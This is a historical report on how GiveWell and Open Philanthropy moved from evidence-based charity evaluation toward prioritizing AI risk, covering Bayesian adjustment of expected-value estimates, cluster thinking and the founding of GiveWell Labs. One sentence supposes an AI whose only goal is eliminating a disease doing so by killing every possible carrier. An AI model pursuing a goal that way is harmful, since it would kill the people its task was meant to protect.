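# How Open Philanthropy began and came to prioritize risks from advanced AI

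## GiveWell before 2011 and the ideas this history needs

Open Philanthropy is a grantmaking organization in San Francisco that changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007. Most of its money has come from Cari Tuna, a former journalist, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana. Tuna and Moskovitz created the foundation Good Ventures in 2011. According to Coefficient Giving (2025), the organization has directed more than $4 billion in gifts since 2014.

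In May 2016 Open Philanthropy made potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence a top priority. GiveWell had made its name by asking charities for evidence that their programs already saved or improved lives, and nobody could supply that kind of evidence about AI systems that did not yet exist. Karnofsky, who led the work at both organizations, had written in 2007 that research and advocacy should face a burden of proof a thousand times higher than direct help to individuals. This report explains how he and his colleagues changed their position over the next nine years.

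### A test for charities

GiveWell began as a spare-time project. According to GiveWell's *Our Story*, eight friends in the finance industry wanted to know where to donate, but found that charities published little about whether their work succeeded. Private foundations refused to share what they had learned. In 2007 Karnofsky and Hassenfeld left their jobs, raised $300,000 from former coworkers and began working on the question full time.

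The founders' first plan, which appears among the summer 2007 posts collected with GiveWell's *Philanthropy strikes back*, was to use small grants to get charities to share their records. The Clear Fund would give $25,000 in each of five causes. Two of the causes were preventing death and extreme debilitation in Africa and helping people there support themselves. The other three were early childhood, schooling and employment in New York City. Each cause had between 25 and 100 eligible organizations. In the first round, each applicant would send the material it had on one program it had already documented and evaluated well. The founders expected this request alone to reduce the number of applicants. They would then investigate about ten charities per cause and publish full reviews of about five. The budget for the year was around $240,000.

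GiveWell looked for charities that were "proven, cost-effective, and scalable". This meant that there was empirical evidence that their programs improved lives, that they did a great deal of good per dollar, and that they could use further donations to do more of the same work. GiveWell's *Our Criteria* (2012) called this last condition "room for more funding". Its *Process for Identifying Top Charities* (2013) described the ideal as "a maximally confident, linear, quantified link between donations and outcomes", such as a price per life saved. "Linear" means that doubling a donation doubles the result.

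Insecticide-treated bed nets came close to that ideal. Academic studies had shown that distributing nets reduces malaria and saves lives, an analyst could estimate the cost per death averted, and the remaining question was whether a given charity would spend the next dollar on more nets. GiveWell reviewed 59 applications in global health and development in its first year and learned that the best evidence usually concerned a type of program. Karnofsky (2012) recalled in *Some History Behind Our Shifting Approach to Research* that charities' own evaluations added little. GiveWell therefore reversed the order of its next round of research, first listing the programs with strong evidence and then searching the websites of more than 300 charities for groups that concentrated on them. It found few. Governments and very large funders deliver most such programs, and when Karnofsky asked charities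 what they would do with unrestricted money, many replied by asking what he wanted to fund.

The founders also considered recommending an ineffective charity worse than overlooking a good one, because the first mistake wasted donors' money while the second still left them with the other good charities on the list. On the page of GiveWell's *Charity reviews vs. movie reviews* (2010), Karnofsky called himself "unapologetic about our bias toward charities working on tangible, measurable goals". A test with this bias will reject nearly every project whose results come late or are hard to measure, including some that would have turned out to be the best available.

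### What the test left out

Karnofsky argued for this consequence openly. Foundations liked to contrast "philanthropy", which attacks root causes, with mere "charity", which manages symptoms. In *Charity vs. philanthropy*, a summer 2007 post on GiveWell's blog, he sided with managing symptoms. He asked why the Gates Foundation was paying for research on new drugs when severe diarrhea was killing millions of children a year and a packet of nutrients costing pennies could treat it. He also asked why Google was paying for a film to raise awareness of polio when fewer than 2,000 reported cases remained and proven methods could attack the disease directly.

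His reason was that uncertainty compounds. He wrote that his confidence in a strategy "falls exponentially" as it gets longer and more complicated. For example, a plan with ten independent steps, each 90 percent likely to work, succeeds about 35 percent of the time. At 70 percent per step, it succeeds less than 3 percent of the time. Research projects also had to compete for the best scientists, and advocacy had to compete for political attention. He applied the thousandfold burden of proof to these strategies. This excluded most work on government policy and scientific research, and it ruled out speculative projects entirely because they had neither trials nor a cost per result to support them.

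Karnofsky allowed exceptions, but he wanted donors to help people directly by default, document what they did and learn from it, because he distrusted anyone who would "spend 20 years trying to implement an untried master plan". Greg Simon, president of the medical research advocacy group FasterCures, was responding to a New York Times article about the two founders, both then 26, when he criticized them. Simon (2007), in *GiveWell’s Not Getting It Well*, called them "refugees from Wall Street" and protested that medical research is not charity. The cheap nutrient packets in Karnofsky's own example came out of medical research, and a donor who applied his test before that research succeeded would not have funded it.

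Karnofsky applied the rule less strictly than he stated it. In 2008 he gave his own money to a group fighting Proposition 8, the California ballot measure against same-sex marriage. In *All posts by Holden*, he described the gift as "about as far from our normal focus as it gets". In January 2010 Nick Beckstead, a philosophy student at Rutgers University who later joined Open Philanthropy, asked GiveWell's mailing list whether donors should give at once or wait for better options. Karnofsky replied in the thread, *Giving Now vs Giving Later* (Beckstead 2010), that GiveWell would probably not find much better options within international aid in the next two to five years. He saw a good chance of finding one in another area, "particularly disease research".

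That August, GiveWell's *Needed from major funders* (2010) limited the test to individual donors, who cannot follow a charity closely. A major philanthropist with the time and money to watch a small, untested organization, hold it to account and evaluate the results could sensibly take the risk. On this reading, the test protected donors who had to rely on someone else's checking, and it implied nothing about whether bed nets do more good than research. This explains why a very rich donor would call for a different method, but not the choice of AI, about which Karnofsky had separate doubts.

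### First contact with AI risk

Karnofsky heard about AI risk in GiveWell's first year. His 2016 account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, names Michael Vassar and Carl Shulman among the people he began meeting in 2007 who had unfamiliar ideas about how to do as much good as possible. Some evidence of the acquaintance survives on GiveWell's blog, where Vassar commented the morning after GiveWell (2007) published a December post on whether the big foundations were true experts or "an old boys' club".

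These people later became part of effective altruism, the movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find how to do the most good. The term became prominent only in 2013. In 2007 they gathered around the blog Overcoming Bias, and later around its successor, Less Wrong, which was mostly about rationality. Several had ties to the Singularity Institute, which was associated with the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Vassar was its president by 2010.

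They pointed Karnofsky to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that reducing existential risk is the most promising way to do good. An existential risk is one that would destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Open Philanthropy later preferred the wider term "global catastrophic risk". GiveWell's *Potential global catastrophic risk focus areas* used this term for any risk bad enough to change humanity's very long-term course for the worse, such as a pandemic that killed half the world's population and set back civilization for centuries.

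Vassar, Shulman and others singled out AI within this class, and in particular what Karnofsky calls the value alignment problem, which is how to give a powerful AI system objectives that match human values. For instance, a system whose only goal was to eliminate a disease might do so by killing everyone who could carry it.

Karnofsky found the subject fascinating. He accepted that extremely powerful AI seemed possible in principle, that it could rank among the most important developments in history, and that nobody had grounds to assume it would share human aims. But he felt unqualified to judge the Singularity Institute's ideas, so he gave most weight to the lack of impressive endorsements from people with relevant expertise. He reasoned roughly that such an important topic ought to have experts, and that some of them would say so if the arguments were sound. Hardly any did, so he thought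 they probably had strong counterarguments that he had not heard and that they were not bothering to write down. This is a sensible inference for an outsider, but it works only if experts exist and have considered the question.

Karnofsky had other reasons for doubt. Staff at the institute thought there was a real chance that they would build human-level AI themselves, well before anyone else. The community had few accomplishments he could point to. Its arguments struck him as short and abstract. Bostrom's essay *Astronomical Waste*, for example, took about five pages to conclude that utilitarians should simply minimize existential risk. When Karnofsky tried such arguments on friends, they found that the arguments "seem crazy in a way that's hard to refute explicitly". He also distrusted his own enjoyment of the arguments, because he suspected that he overrated people who talked the way he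 did.

These doubts came from the same outlook as GiveWell. By his own description, Karnofsky in 2007 thought any one person's reasoning very unreliable and instead trusted "feedback loops", in which people try something, see how it goes, adjust and try again. Charities can fail the people they serve and still please their donors, whereas a business that serves its customers badly loses money. He hoped GiveWell would supply the missing feedback through measurement and public criticism. There was almost nothing to measure in work on AI risk, and as far as he could see its supporters had sought little outside criticism.

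Karnofsky wrote this account nine years after the first meetings, when he had already changed his mind, so he may have misremembered some details. Documents from the time agree with it on the main points. GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), a post he published that June, acknowledged "enormous risks and upsides" from AI and called it a shame that many people laughed at the subject, but also stated that the Singularity Institute was not a strong opportunity for a donor. Karnofsky admitted that all he knew came from the two blogs and from conversations with Vassar. When a reader objected that GiveWell's "standard methodology" could not handle such a problem, he agreed and said he hoped to expand the kinds of work GiveWell did. He was appealing to expert opinion by February 2011, when he told the institute's staff that people who ought to know better mostly seemed to ignore their arguments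 (Karnofsky, 2011).

### Expected value and the dispute of 2010

In a comment on the June 2010 post, a reader, Paul Crowley, asked how any charity for people alive today could compete with one that reduced existential risk even slightly. His question relied on expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For example, a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths equals one expected death. Karnofsky said he would pay to avert that chance, provided he had "high confidence in the quantification".

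He had difficulty with events whose probability he could not estimate beyond a feeling that they were very unlikely. He thought that investing heavily on that basis meant falling for "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff dominates a decision. He also complained that the arguments for existential risk charities sounded "non-contingent", meaning that they would sound just as good whatever the facts about the world or the charity.

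Beckstead replied that a donor needs only a lower bound on the probability. Someone may have no idea what the copper market will look like in thirty years and still be sure that the chance of a boom exceeds one in a thousand. He thought it plausible that a lifetime of effective donations could cut existential risk by one part in a billion, and if so the mugging charge fails. But with about seven billion people alive, a cut of that size would save about seven lives in expectation, and a lifetime of gifts to a good health charity might well save more. Reducing existential risk would do more good only if the cut were larger or if future generations counted for a great deal. Karnofsky did value future generations, and he thought a project that lowered the odds of a planet-wide catastrophe by 1 percent would deserve a lot of investment, but he did not believe that any project he had heard of would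 do so.

### New criteria and new names

GiveWell's method changed before his view of AI did. In September 2011 GiveWell announced GiveWell Labs, a research arm open to gifts of any form in any sector. Tuna and Moskovitz became its partners. The Washington Post's *Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz* describes Tuna as a novice Wall Street Journal reporter when the couple met in 2009.

For this work, as Karnofsky (2017), in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, explained, the staff dropped the emphasis on proven organizations and looked for important, neglected and tractable causes:

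- Importance is how much is at stake: a disease that kills a million people a year matters more than one that kills a thousand.
- Neglectedness is how little others do: an extra researcher adds more to a field of ten than to a field of ten thousand. Early documents call this criterion "crowdedness".
- Tractability is how far money can help: a donor can pay for a vaccine trial but cannot pay to stop earthquakes.

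None of these criteria requires evidence that a program has already worked, so a cause such as AI risk could be compared with other causes.

The organization that applied these ideas has had several names and legal forms. Since June 2017 it has been a limited liability company, which gives it fewer tax benefits but more freedom to recommend investments and political donations. It announced its present name, Coefficient Giving, in 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Karnofsky left in April 2024. According to a GiveWell (2017) page updated in December 2025, Tuna chairs Coefficient Giving and sits on GiveWell's board, while Hassenfeld runs GiveWell and sits on Coefficient Giving's board.

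| Date | Name | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| September 2011 | GiveWell Labs | Research arm within GiveWell |
| August 2014 | Open Philanthropy Project | Partnership of GiveWell and Good Ventures, still part of GiveWell |
| June 1, 2017 | Open Philanthropy Project, later Open Philanthropy | Independent limited liability company |
| November 18, 2025 | Coefficient Giving | The same organization under a new name |

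## GiveWell's case against taking expected-value estimates literally, 2011 to 2014

In 2010 Karnofsky had objected to multiplying an enormous payoff by a probability nobody could estimate, but he had no general theory of why this was wrong. He offered one in August 2011, three weeks before GiveWell announced GiveWell Labs. In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)*, he argued that donors who rank charities by very rough estimates will choose badly even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning as likely to be too low as too high. He said donors should instead adjust every estimate of a charity's value toward what giving usually achieves, with larger adjustments for rougher estimates.

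One of Karnofsky's targets was Giving What We Can, a group whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities. In 2010 Will Crouch, the philosopher now known as William MacAskill, had argued there for Deworm the World, which spent about 74 percent of its money on programs against parasitic worms. A standard reference estimated that deworming cost $3.40 per year of healthy life gained. Crouch calculated that if the other 26 percent of the budget achieved nothing, the cost would rise only to $4.60, still slightly better than the most optimistic figure for tuberculosis treatment. He therefore thought the charity could be recommended before questions about the rest of its spending were answered. His calculation allowed for wasted money but took the $3.40 estimate literally. Karnofsky also had in mind the argument, familiar from the 2010 dispute, that "any imaginable probability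 of success" would put charities working against human extinction first.

He began with everyday examples. Suppose a man can save a drowning child by ruining his $1,000 suit, but guesses wildly that spending $1,000 on medical research would save two lives. If he takes his guess literally, he lets the child drown. Likewise, few people would prefer a restaurant with three reviews averaging five stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. The website BeerAdvocate accounts for small numbers of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, and one with a hundred scores 4.88.

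### Deriving the adjustment

Charities have no review counts, so Karnofsky needed another way to measure how much weight a donor should give an estimate. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics at GiveWell's request, using Bayes's rule for revising a belief based on evidence.

Let θ be the true value of a gift. Before seeing any estimate, the donor believes that θ follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m and variance s². This belief is the prior. An analyst then produces an estimate x, which equals θ plus a random error with mean zero and variance e². By Bayes's rule, the probability of each value of θ, given x, is proportional to

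exp(−(θ − m)² / 2s²) × exp(−(x − θ)² / 2e²)

Adding the exponents and completing the square in θ gives another bell curve, with mean

(m/s² + x/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

and variance 1 / (1/s² + 1/e²). The new mean is an average of the prior and the estimate, and each has a weight of one over its variance. A precise estimate therefore dominates the prior, and a noisy one barely changes it.

Karnofsky set m = 0 and s = 1, so an average gift scores zero and a score of one puts a charity in roughly the top 16 percent. The adjusted value is then x / (1 + e²). An estimate of 10 falls to 5 when e = 1, and to 10/101, or about 0.1, when e = 10, which is hardly better than average.

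Karnofsky then considered estimates so rough that the error is as large as the claim. If e = x, the adjusted value is x / (1 + x²), which is 0.5 when x is 1, 0.4 when x is 2, 0.1 when x is 10 and 0.01 when x is 100. The adjusted value peaks at x = 1 and falls as x increases further. He offered this as an answer to Pascal's mugging, since beyond that peak a mugger who promises more lowers the adjusted value of his offer.

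A fixed discount does not have that effect. If a donor assumes a 99.99 percent chance that a claimed value of x is really zero, the expected value is still 0.0001x, which grows without limit as x grows. In Karnofsky's model, the discount grows with the claim, and an estimate of 1,000 is cut to about a millionth of its face value. For this reason, he thought donors who multiplied their estimates by 10 percent or 1 percent, and felt they were being cautious, had often not been nearly cautious enough.

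### More evidence instead of larger numbers

In November 2011 he extended the model to show how a large claim could become credible. GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* supposes that K independent estimates all equal x, each with a standard error of x. The variance of their average is then x²/K, and the adjusted value is Kx / (K + x²). The adjusted value now peaks at x = √K, where it equals √K/2.

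| Claim (x) | One estimate | Four independent estimates | One hundred independent estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.92 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 5.00 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.99 |

Karnofsky concluded that a donor with good information should concentrate on measuring x, and a donor with poor information on raising K. He warned that formal cost-effectiveness estimates are rarely independent, because analysts use the same data and simplifications. GiveWell instead tried to check a charity's claims in unrelated ways, more as an investigative journalist would.

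For example, Karnofsky preferred bed nets to deworming. Nets had shown similar benefits in several randomized trials and several national campaigns, and deaths are easy to count. For deworming, he knew of only one randomized study that tried to measure the effects on people outside the treated group, and it covered 75 schools in one part of Kenya. Deworming was far more cost-effective according to the source Crouch cited, but Karnofsky thought the estimate might be badly wrong. By November, GiveWell had discovered serious flaws in a leading source of such estimates for aid programs.

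The curve eventually falls only if the error grows faster than the square root of the claim. Toby Ord, the philosopher who co-founded Giving What We Can, doubted that the error should grow as fast as the claim and suggested x/2 or √x instead. With an error of x/2, the curve still turns down, but later, at x = 2. With an error of √x, the adjusted value is x / (1 + x), which keeps rising toward 1. Karnofsky defended making the error proportional to the claim, arguing that a back-of-the-envelope estimate is about equally likely to be worthless whatever its size.

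Another reader, Ron Noble, found the downturn hard to believe. In this model, the more strongly a rough estimate suggests that a charity is the best ever, the more seriously the donor must take the possibility that it is the worst. Karnofsky replied that this oddity disappears if the distributions apply to the logarithm of the value, so that no charity can score below zero. He also found the downturn natural, because he would have suspected a mistake if he had calculated that bed nets save a life for $0.0001.

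That is a good reason to suspect the calculation is wrong. It applies less well when the large number comes from something well understood, such as how many people human extinction would kill, and the only doubt is whether a donation can change the odds.

### Choosing the prior

A donor needs a prior to adjust an estimate, and Karnofsky admitted that nobody could derive one for charity. A deworming charity might be compared with other deworming charities, health charities, all charities or all altruistic spending, and nobody had the averages for any of these groups. He relied instead on intuition, formed by his own experience and by years of finding that estimates looked worse the longer GiveWell examined them. He granted that people can use intuition as an excuse to believe what they want.

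Differences in the prior matter a great deal. David Barry, a reader of the blog, took a figure of $100 per life saved and assumed it described a charity in the top 5 percent. If the middle 95 percent of charities differed in cost per life saved by a factor of 10,000, which he took to be GiveWell's view, a typical charity would save a life for about $4,500. If they differed by a factor of only 10, which he took to be Giving What We Can's view, it would do so for about $260. The two groups could therefore accept the same published figure and the same rule for revising beliefs but still disagree about what to fund.

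Karnofsky also posted the argument of GiveWell's *Why We Can’t Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They’re Unbiased)* on Less Wrong, where Yudkowsky objected in the comments to the example in which an estimate of 10 is adjusted down to 5. The prior and the estimate barely overlap, so he thought at least one of them had to be wrong. His objection holds for this example, because a donor with that prior should expect an estimate that high less than once in a trillion tries, and should question the assumptions rather than settle on 5. But when the estimate's error is 10, an estimate of 10 is quite ordinary, so the objection does not undermine Karnofsky's treatment of very rough estimates.

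Carl Shulman objected to using a normal distribution, or bell curve, as the prior. It makes extreme values so unlikely that the chance of a charity being seven standard deviations above the median is one in hundreds of billions. Yet vaccination in poor countries appeared to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending in rich ones, and smallpox eradication and the Green Revolution in agriculture had done even more good. A donor with a normal prior could never believe in such successes, even after they happened, because fraud or error would always seem more likely.

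Shulman added a "Charity Doomsday Argument". If humanity has a fair chance of a long and populous future, some charitable work, such as tracking dangerous asteroids, is immensely valuable. But the normal prior implies that no charity is that valuable, so humanity must not have a fair chance of such a future. Shulman thought it absurd to reach that conclusion from an intuition about charities.

Karnofsky conceded that nobody should hold a normal prior over the number of lives saved. He thought the result would survive with a prior on the logarithm, and with most heavy-tailed priors, in which extreme values are rare but far from impossible. He thought this depended on whether the probability of doing at least X amount of good falls faster than X rises. This is the right test when errors are proportional to the claim. If the probability falls faster, the donor's adjusted estimate stays close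 to the prior average even when the claim is extremely large. If it falls more slowly, the adjusted estimate keeps growing with the claim, and the expected value of charity under the prior is infinite even before any evidence arrives.

*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a long reply posted on Less Wrong in March 2013, showed that passing that test does not settle the matter against existential risk charities. It uses a prior in which one charity in a thousand saves at least 1,000 lives per million dollars and one in a million saves at least 100,000. The second result is 100 times as good as the first and 1,000 times as rare, so a charity claiming the second result starts with only a tenfold handicap, which fairly ordinary evidence can overcome. Just knowing what a charity is trying to do rules out most of the million charities. People also overcome much longer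 odds every day. The chance that a given passer-by in a foreign city is an old friend may be one in billions, but a good look at the face is enough to recognize them.

The same reply included an estimate for asteroids. It assumed that an impact that kills everyone occurs about once in a hundred million years, or a one-in-a-million chance per century. Preventing such an impact for a century would save about 10,000 of the people now alive, in expectation. Astronomers had ruled out an imminent impact for roughly $100 million, or $10,000 per life before counting any future generations. GiveWell's best aid charities saved a life for around $1,000, so a donor who cares even moderately about the future would find the asteroid work competitive. The asteroid probability comes from the record of past impacts, and no comparable record exists for AI.

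Another objection was that an analyst who lowers a figure because it looks too good to be true has already applied a prior, so a donor who lowers it again applies the same skepticism twice.

Karnofsky said he agreed with the title of the reply. His prior was about how one action compares with the alternatives, and did not assign a tiny probability to any particular event. A donor comparing bed nets with work on extinction could overrate the work on extinction, but could also underrate the bed nets, since people whose lives improve go on to affect others. He still thought the historical record justified skepticism, because rough calculations had assigned enormous value to many projects and few had delivered it. But if each of those projects had only a 10 percent chance of success, a handful of failures is weak evidence that the estimates were wrong.

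### Whether a rough estimate is better than none

Ord accepted that donors should adjust estimates toward a prior, and said that Giving What We Can already did so informally. He thought Karnofsky had conflated two questions, whether to maximize expected value and how to calculate it. Karnofsky did not dispute the goal of maximizing expected value. Amodei replied in the comments that the practical question matters as much as the philosophical one, because expected value can be the right goal but a bad working method. He compared using it as a method to explaining the Second World War by simulating every particle on Earth.

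Jonah Sinick, who later worked at GiveWell, defended expected-value calculations. He argued that the best projects may do thousands of times more good than good ones, and that people relying on intuition are poor at noticing the difference between a factor of 10 and a factor of 1,000. He expected detailed models to help most in comparing global catastrophic risks with each other and with aid. Amodei doubted this. He wrote that the existential risks he then took seriously were mainly asteroid impacts and nuclear war, and that the more extreme technologies people worried about were too distant and too poorly understood for a model to be much use.

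Psychological research offers some support for Sinick's side. In 2013 another reader, Tobi Fankhänel, cited the psychologist Robyn Dawes's finding that simple formulas that add up a few scores often predict better than experts' overall judgment. Karnofsky answered that such formulas have little in common with an expected-value calculation, which can be complicated and rely on guesses at every step. The distinction is fair, but Dawes's finding still counts against relying on intuition to combine evidence.

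In practice, Karnofsky still used the estimates, but for limited purposes. A low estimate was enough to reject a charity, because good evidence does not make a weak program more effective. A very high estimate justified further investigation. Among charities above a certain threshold, GiveWell stopped ranking by estimate and compared the quality of the evidence instead.

Decision analysts call a related problem the optimizer's curse. Suppose ten charities do exactly the same amount of good, and an analyst estimates each with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the ten will on average be about 1.5 too high, because it is the one with the largest upward error. Shrinking the estimates toward a correct prior removes this bias. If the charities have the same prior and their estimates are equally uncertain, the formula shrinks every estimate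 by the same fraction and their order stays the same. The adjustment can change which charity is chosen when some estimates are much rougher than others, as in a comparison of bed nets with research on AI.

### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

By 2014 GiveWell was comparing causes as different as factory farming, global health and catastrophic risk. Karnofsky set out a more general account of how to make such comparisons in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), which distinguishes two ways of reaching a decision. In sequence thinking, a person builds one model, fills in a best guess at each step and accepts the result. In cluster thinking, a person considers the decision from several perspectives, works out what each one implies and limits the influence of any that is highly uncertain, however much is at stake from that perspective.

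His example was a choice between a charity that vaccinates children and one that does basic research to improve the odds of space colonization. He used variables for the initial estimates, but suppose they are one life saved per $1,000 for vaccines and ten lives saved per dollar for space research.

A sequence thinker halves the vaccine estimate because the evidence may be overstated, then halves it again for doubts about the organization. That leaves one life saved per $4,000. She cuts the space estimate by 95 percent because it is speculative, then by 75 percent for doubts about the organization, by 80 percent because experts seem to favor vaccines, and by another 95 percent because charities like the vaccine one have a better record. Together these cuts divide the estimate by 8,000, to one life saved per $800. Space research still looks five times as good as vaccines, and it would come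 out ahead whenever its initial estimate was more than 2,000 times the vaccine estimate.

A cluster thinker considering the same facts gives little weight to the calculation favoring space research because it is so uncertain. Vaccines have a good estimated value, and that estimate is fairly solid. The quality of the organizations, expert opinion and the general track record also favor vaccines, and he has reasonable confidence in each. He funds vaccines, and would do so even if the space estimate were a million times higher.

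Karnofsky thought that cluster thinking led to better decisions, partly because one wrong step can ruin a long chain of reasoning. The economist Robin Hanson had justified paying for cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, with ten propositions that he thought were each 50 to 80 percent likely. If the true probability of just one of them were 1 in 100,000, his final estimate would be too high by a factor of at least 50,000. Karnofsky also observed that good forecasters combine several models and distrust any that disagrees wildly with the rest. He added that someone who is drunk and has worked out an excellent reason to jump from a height should not trust that reasoning, or any correction for drunkenness made while drunk.

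Robert Wiblin, a member of the effective altruism movement, replied by imagining that astronomers discover the universe is 10²² times larger than anyone believed. If the space charity already had the top score for potential impact, its score could not rise, so the decision would stay the same. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinking makes fewer mistakes, but makes them when the most is at stake. Karnofsky answered that ignoring the discovery could be perfectly rational, given how uncertain the rest of the argument was.

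Beckstead raised a similar worry, arguing that if several solid but trivial considerations favor an action, and someone can imagine a way for it to cause a nuclear meltdown, the risk of a meltdown should outweigh them, even though it is uncertain. Karnofsky clarified that he was limiting how much weight an uncertain argument could carry, not weighing arguments by certainty alone. A moderately certain argument could still matter a great deal if the stakes were high. This answers Beckstead's example if the danger is at least moderately credible, but Karnofsky gave no rule for where to set the limit.

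Karnofsky tried to make the idea precise in a technical supplement, GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, which combines several models by giving the less certain ones less weight. Beckstead tested the formula on two models, one that put the value of an action at 1,000, give or take 10, and another that put it at 10,000, give or take 100. The formula gives about 1,089, although each model has a margin of error of only 1% and a donor who thought them equally likely to be correct would expect 5,500. Karnofsky defended the result by saying that his models were overlapping ways of viewing one question, while Beckstead was treating them as rival theories of which only one could be true. Karnofsky also agreed with Owen Cotton-Barratt, another commenter, that the supplement was too rough to use for real decisions.

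Cluster thinking is also harder to check. Helen Toner, another reader, noted that a person who gives a new reason whenever someone refutes the last one may be weighing many perspectives or rationalizing. Karnofsky admitted that he often mistook one for the other.

### What the argument allowed

The 2011 formula and cluster thinking both exclude the argument that the stakes of AI risk are so large that any chance of success is enough to justify work on it, but neither excludes AI risk as a cause. A 2011 philosophy blog post, *error adjusted expected value*, similarly distinguished a guess that some future technology will destroy the world from the well-established odds of an asteroid strike. Under Karnofsky's rules, supporters of work on AI would have to make their case more reliable by investigating each step and finding independent support for it, since making the payoff larger would not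 help.

He believed that some of them had done this. In the 2014 post he listed ideas that he had first dismissed as naive chains of logic but now considered extremely important, because people had researched them more thoroughly than he had realized. The list included effective altruists' views on which global catastrophic risks were most worrying. He also wrote that the world needed more sequence thinking, since it produces the unusual ideas that cluster thinkers then evaluate.

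Karnofsky was even willing to fund an idea he thought was probably wrong in its current form, as long as the gift helped people test and improve the idea and didn't crowd out a more promising bet. A small donor might be able to make only one or two such bets, but GiveWell expected to influence far more money, so he thought it could support several causes at once, even if the arguments for them relied on conflicting assumptions.

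He did not withdraw the 2011 argument when he later backed work on AI risk. In his 2016 account for Open Philanthropy, he maintained that he had always been willing to pursue strange ideas, but only after investigating them thoroughly. He would now spend more time investigating them, and would need less proof that experts had ignored an idea rather than refuted it.

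## GiveWell Labs and the money of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, 2011 to 2014

When Karnofsky published his argument about expected value in August 2011, GiveWell still recommended only charities that could pass a strict test of evidence. Three weeks later, on September 8, he announced GiveWell Labs, a part of its research that would not be limited to such charities. He wrote in *Announcing GiveWell Labs* (2011) that GiveWell would spend about 25 percent of its research time on the project over the next year and the rest on international aid charities. Donors he did not name had committed at least $1 million in advance to whatever projects GiveWell Labs chose.

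GiveWell Labs removed two constraints on GiveWell. GiveWell had declared in advance which areas it would search and turned away charities outside them. It also had to recommend charities before it knew how much money would follow. Because a recommendation might bring in $1,000 or $1 million, GiveWell could recommend only groups able to use almost any amount well. A research team that needed exactly $400,000 for one experiment would have been a poor choice, since donors might send too little to start the work or far more than the team could use. With $1 million already committed, GiveWell could offer to pay for the whole experiment.

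In *Why GiveWell Labs?*, Karnofsky (2011) wrote that most of the money GiveWell influenced came from a small number of large donors. GiveWell's existing research suited people who gave less than $1 million a year, but those who gave more usually wanted to fund entire projects. He hoped GiveWell Labs would enable GiveWell to advise these larger donors.

He recognized that a funder willing to consider anything would lack the contacts and experience of a specialist, and might follow whims. But he thought a new donor who guessed at a field and stayed in it ran a greater risk, because the choice of field might matter more than any later decision. The best field could also change quickly. Medical research for poor countries may have been an excellent choice until the Gates Foundation began trying to fund the best projects.

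The new criteria made unproven work eligible, whereas under the 2007 test a project without a track record had failed at once. Karnofsky set out the criteria that October in *GiveWell Labs* (2011). A project should either have a chance of going extremely well or be very likely to do a respectable amount of good. It should also need the money, and have either goals clear enough for outsiders to recognize failure or people whom GiveWell trusted. Delivering bed nets by established methods did poorly on the chance of extreme success.

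### The donors

Moskovitz was Mark Zuckerberg's roommate at Harvard when they started Facebook. He left the company in 2008 to start Asana but kept his shares. *Charity on a grand scale* (Loomis, 2011) reported in June 2011 that he still owned 6 percent of Facebook, which investors had recently valued at $50 billion, so his stake was worth $3 billion on paper. He expected almost all of it to go to philanthropy eventually, apart from perhaps $10 million for each child he might have. By December 2014, Forbes put his wealth at $8.1 billion.

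In December 2010 Moskovitz and Tuna joined the Giving Pledge, a campaign by Bill and Melinda Gates and Warren Buffett that asks billionaires to give away at least half their wealth. Tuna, at 25, was the youngest person to sign. In the pledge letter, *Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna*, Moskovitz (2010) did not commit them to any cause but wrote that over the next few years they would "begin to identify the causes to which we can make the most leveraged contributions".

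Moskovitz was busy with Asana, so Tuna left the Wall Street Journal around the start of 2011 to work on their giving full time. Most people told her to choose a cause she felt passionate about. Marc Gunther's *Giving in the Light of Reason*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, recounts that she found this unhelpful because she wanted to do as much good as she could. She read *The Life You Can Save*, in which the philosopher Peter Singer argues that rich people have a duty to give effectively and describes GiveWell's work. A friend then introduced her to Karnofsky, and over Sunday brunch they discussed iodized salt, which cheaply protects children's mental development where diets lack iodine. Tuna wondered how many other promising causes donors had neglected because they sounded dull.

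Moskovitz had already given money to GiveWell, and he told Loomis that he was drawn to "metaphilanthropy", by which he meant work on philanthropy itself.

Tuna joined GiveWell's board in April 2011, five months before it announced GiveWell Labs. Good Ventures made its first grant, of $50,000, to GiveWell. That December, *Guest post from Cari Tuna* announced $500,000 for GiveWell's first choice, the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, and $250,000 for its second, the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, a deworming charity. Tuna hoped Good Ventures would eventually contribute to lasting reductions in poverty and better lives for disadvantaged people. When a reader asked how she picked charities that GiveWell had not recommended, she replied that she wanted exposure to a wide range of methods and fields, such as global health.

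Tuna was already interested in more causes than those first grants covered. The Washington Post reported that asteroid strikes were among the couple's early ideas, and that in 2011 Tuna began a list of possible causes that grew to hundreds of entries, including microfinance, marijuana policy and nuclear security.

### Acting as a single team

After a year of talking to major philanthropists, charities and advisers, Tuna told GiveWell that it came closest to sharing Good Ventures' values and that its research seemed at least as good as any she had seen from a foundation. On June 28, 2012, Karnofsky announced in *GiveWell and Good Ventures* that the two organizations planned to "act as a single team" wherever their interests overlapped.

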